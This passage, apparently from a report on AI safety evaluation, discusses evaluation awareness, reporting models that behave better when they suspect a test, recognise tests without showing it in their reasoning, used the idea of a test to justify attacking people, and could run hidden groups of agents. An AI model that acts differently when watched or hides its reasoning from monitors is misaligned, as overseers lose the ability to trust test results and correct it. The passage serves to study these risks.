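An argument that relies on agents' limited abilities also weakens as those abilities grow. METR had concluded earlier in the year that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small group of agents running without human knowledge, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. It expected more robust groups of this kind to become substantially more plausible within months.

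#### When the model suspects a test

Alignment tests are meant to show how a model will behave in use. They are weaker evidence of this if the model recognises that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers tests in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

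A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily act differently. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2 used tools that read the model's internal state to look for cases where treating the situation as a test had shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The post's main criticism is that Anthropic has published little about how those choices changed, including whether they became better or worse.

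The effect could be large. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 test runs. If suspecting a test doesn't change its behavior, a developer can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than 0.3% of the time. Now suppose the model suspects a test in 960 of those runs, always behaves well when it does, and suspects nothing in real use. Only the other 40 runs are then evidence about real use, and with the same confidence the developer can rule out only misbehavior rates above about 7%.

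This is close to a worst case. A model that was just as suspicious in real use would behave much the same there as in tests. The important questions are therefore how much its suspicion differs between tests and real use, and how much that suspicion affects its behaviour, neither of which the 96% figure measures.

Some evidence suggests that models look better than they are when they suspect they are being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's evaluation awareness and decreased when they added it. But suspicion can also make behaviour worse, as when Mythos 5 used the idea that it was in a test as a reason to attack people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.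 Good behaviour from a suspicious model deserves less weight, because a misaligned model might behave just as well if it thought someone was checking.

The same difficulty affects efforts to show that newer models have improved. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), UK AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about why newer models behaved better. Either better training or greater awareness of being tested could explain the good behaviour. Repeating the tests with that awareness reduced, as in the experiments Hobbhahn describes, would help show which explanation is right.

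Leaving out transcripts in which the model mentions a test is not enough to rule out test awareness. Anthropic chose the main case studies for one audit this way, but acknowledged that subtler forms of awareness could remain. A 2026 overview, *where we are on evaluation awareness*, notes that an earlier Mythos model behaved as if it recognised a test without any sign of this in its written reasoning.

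Agents' written reasoning has been one of the better sources of information about what they are doing. METR found in early 2026 that the most advanced models still needed written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring it was likely to work. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had found that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than expected. An overseer who relies on reading an agent's reasoning would need to retest that method with each new model.
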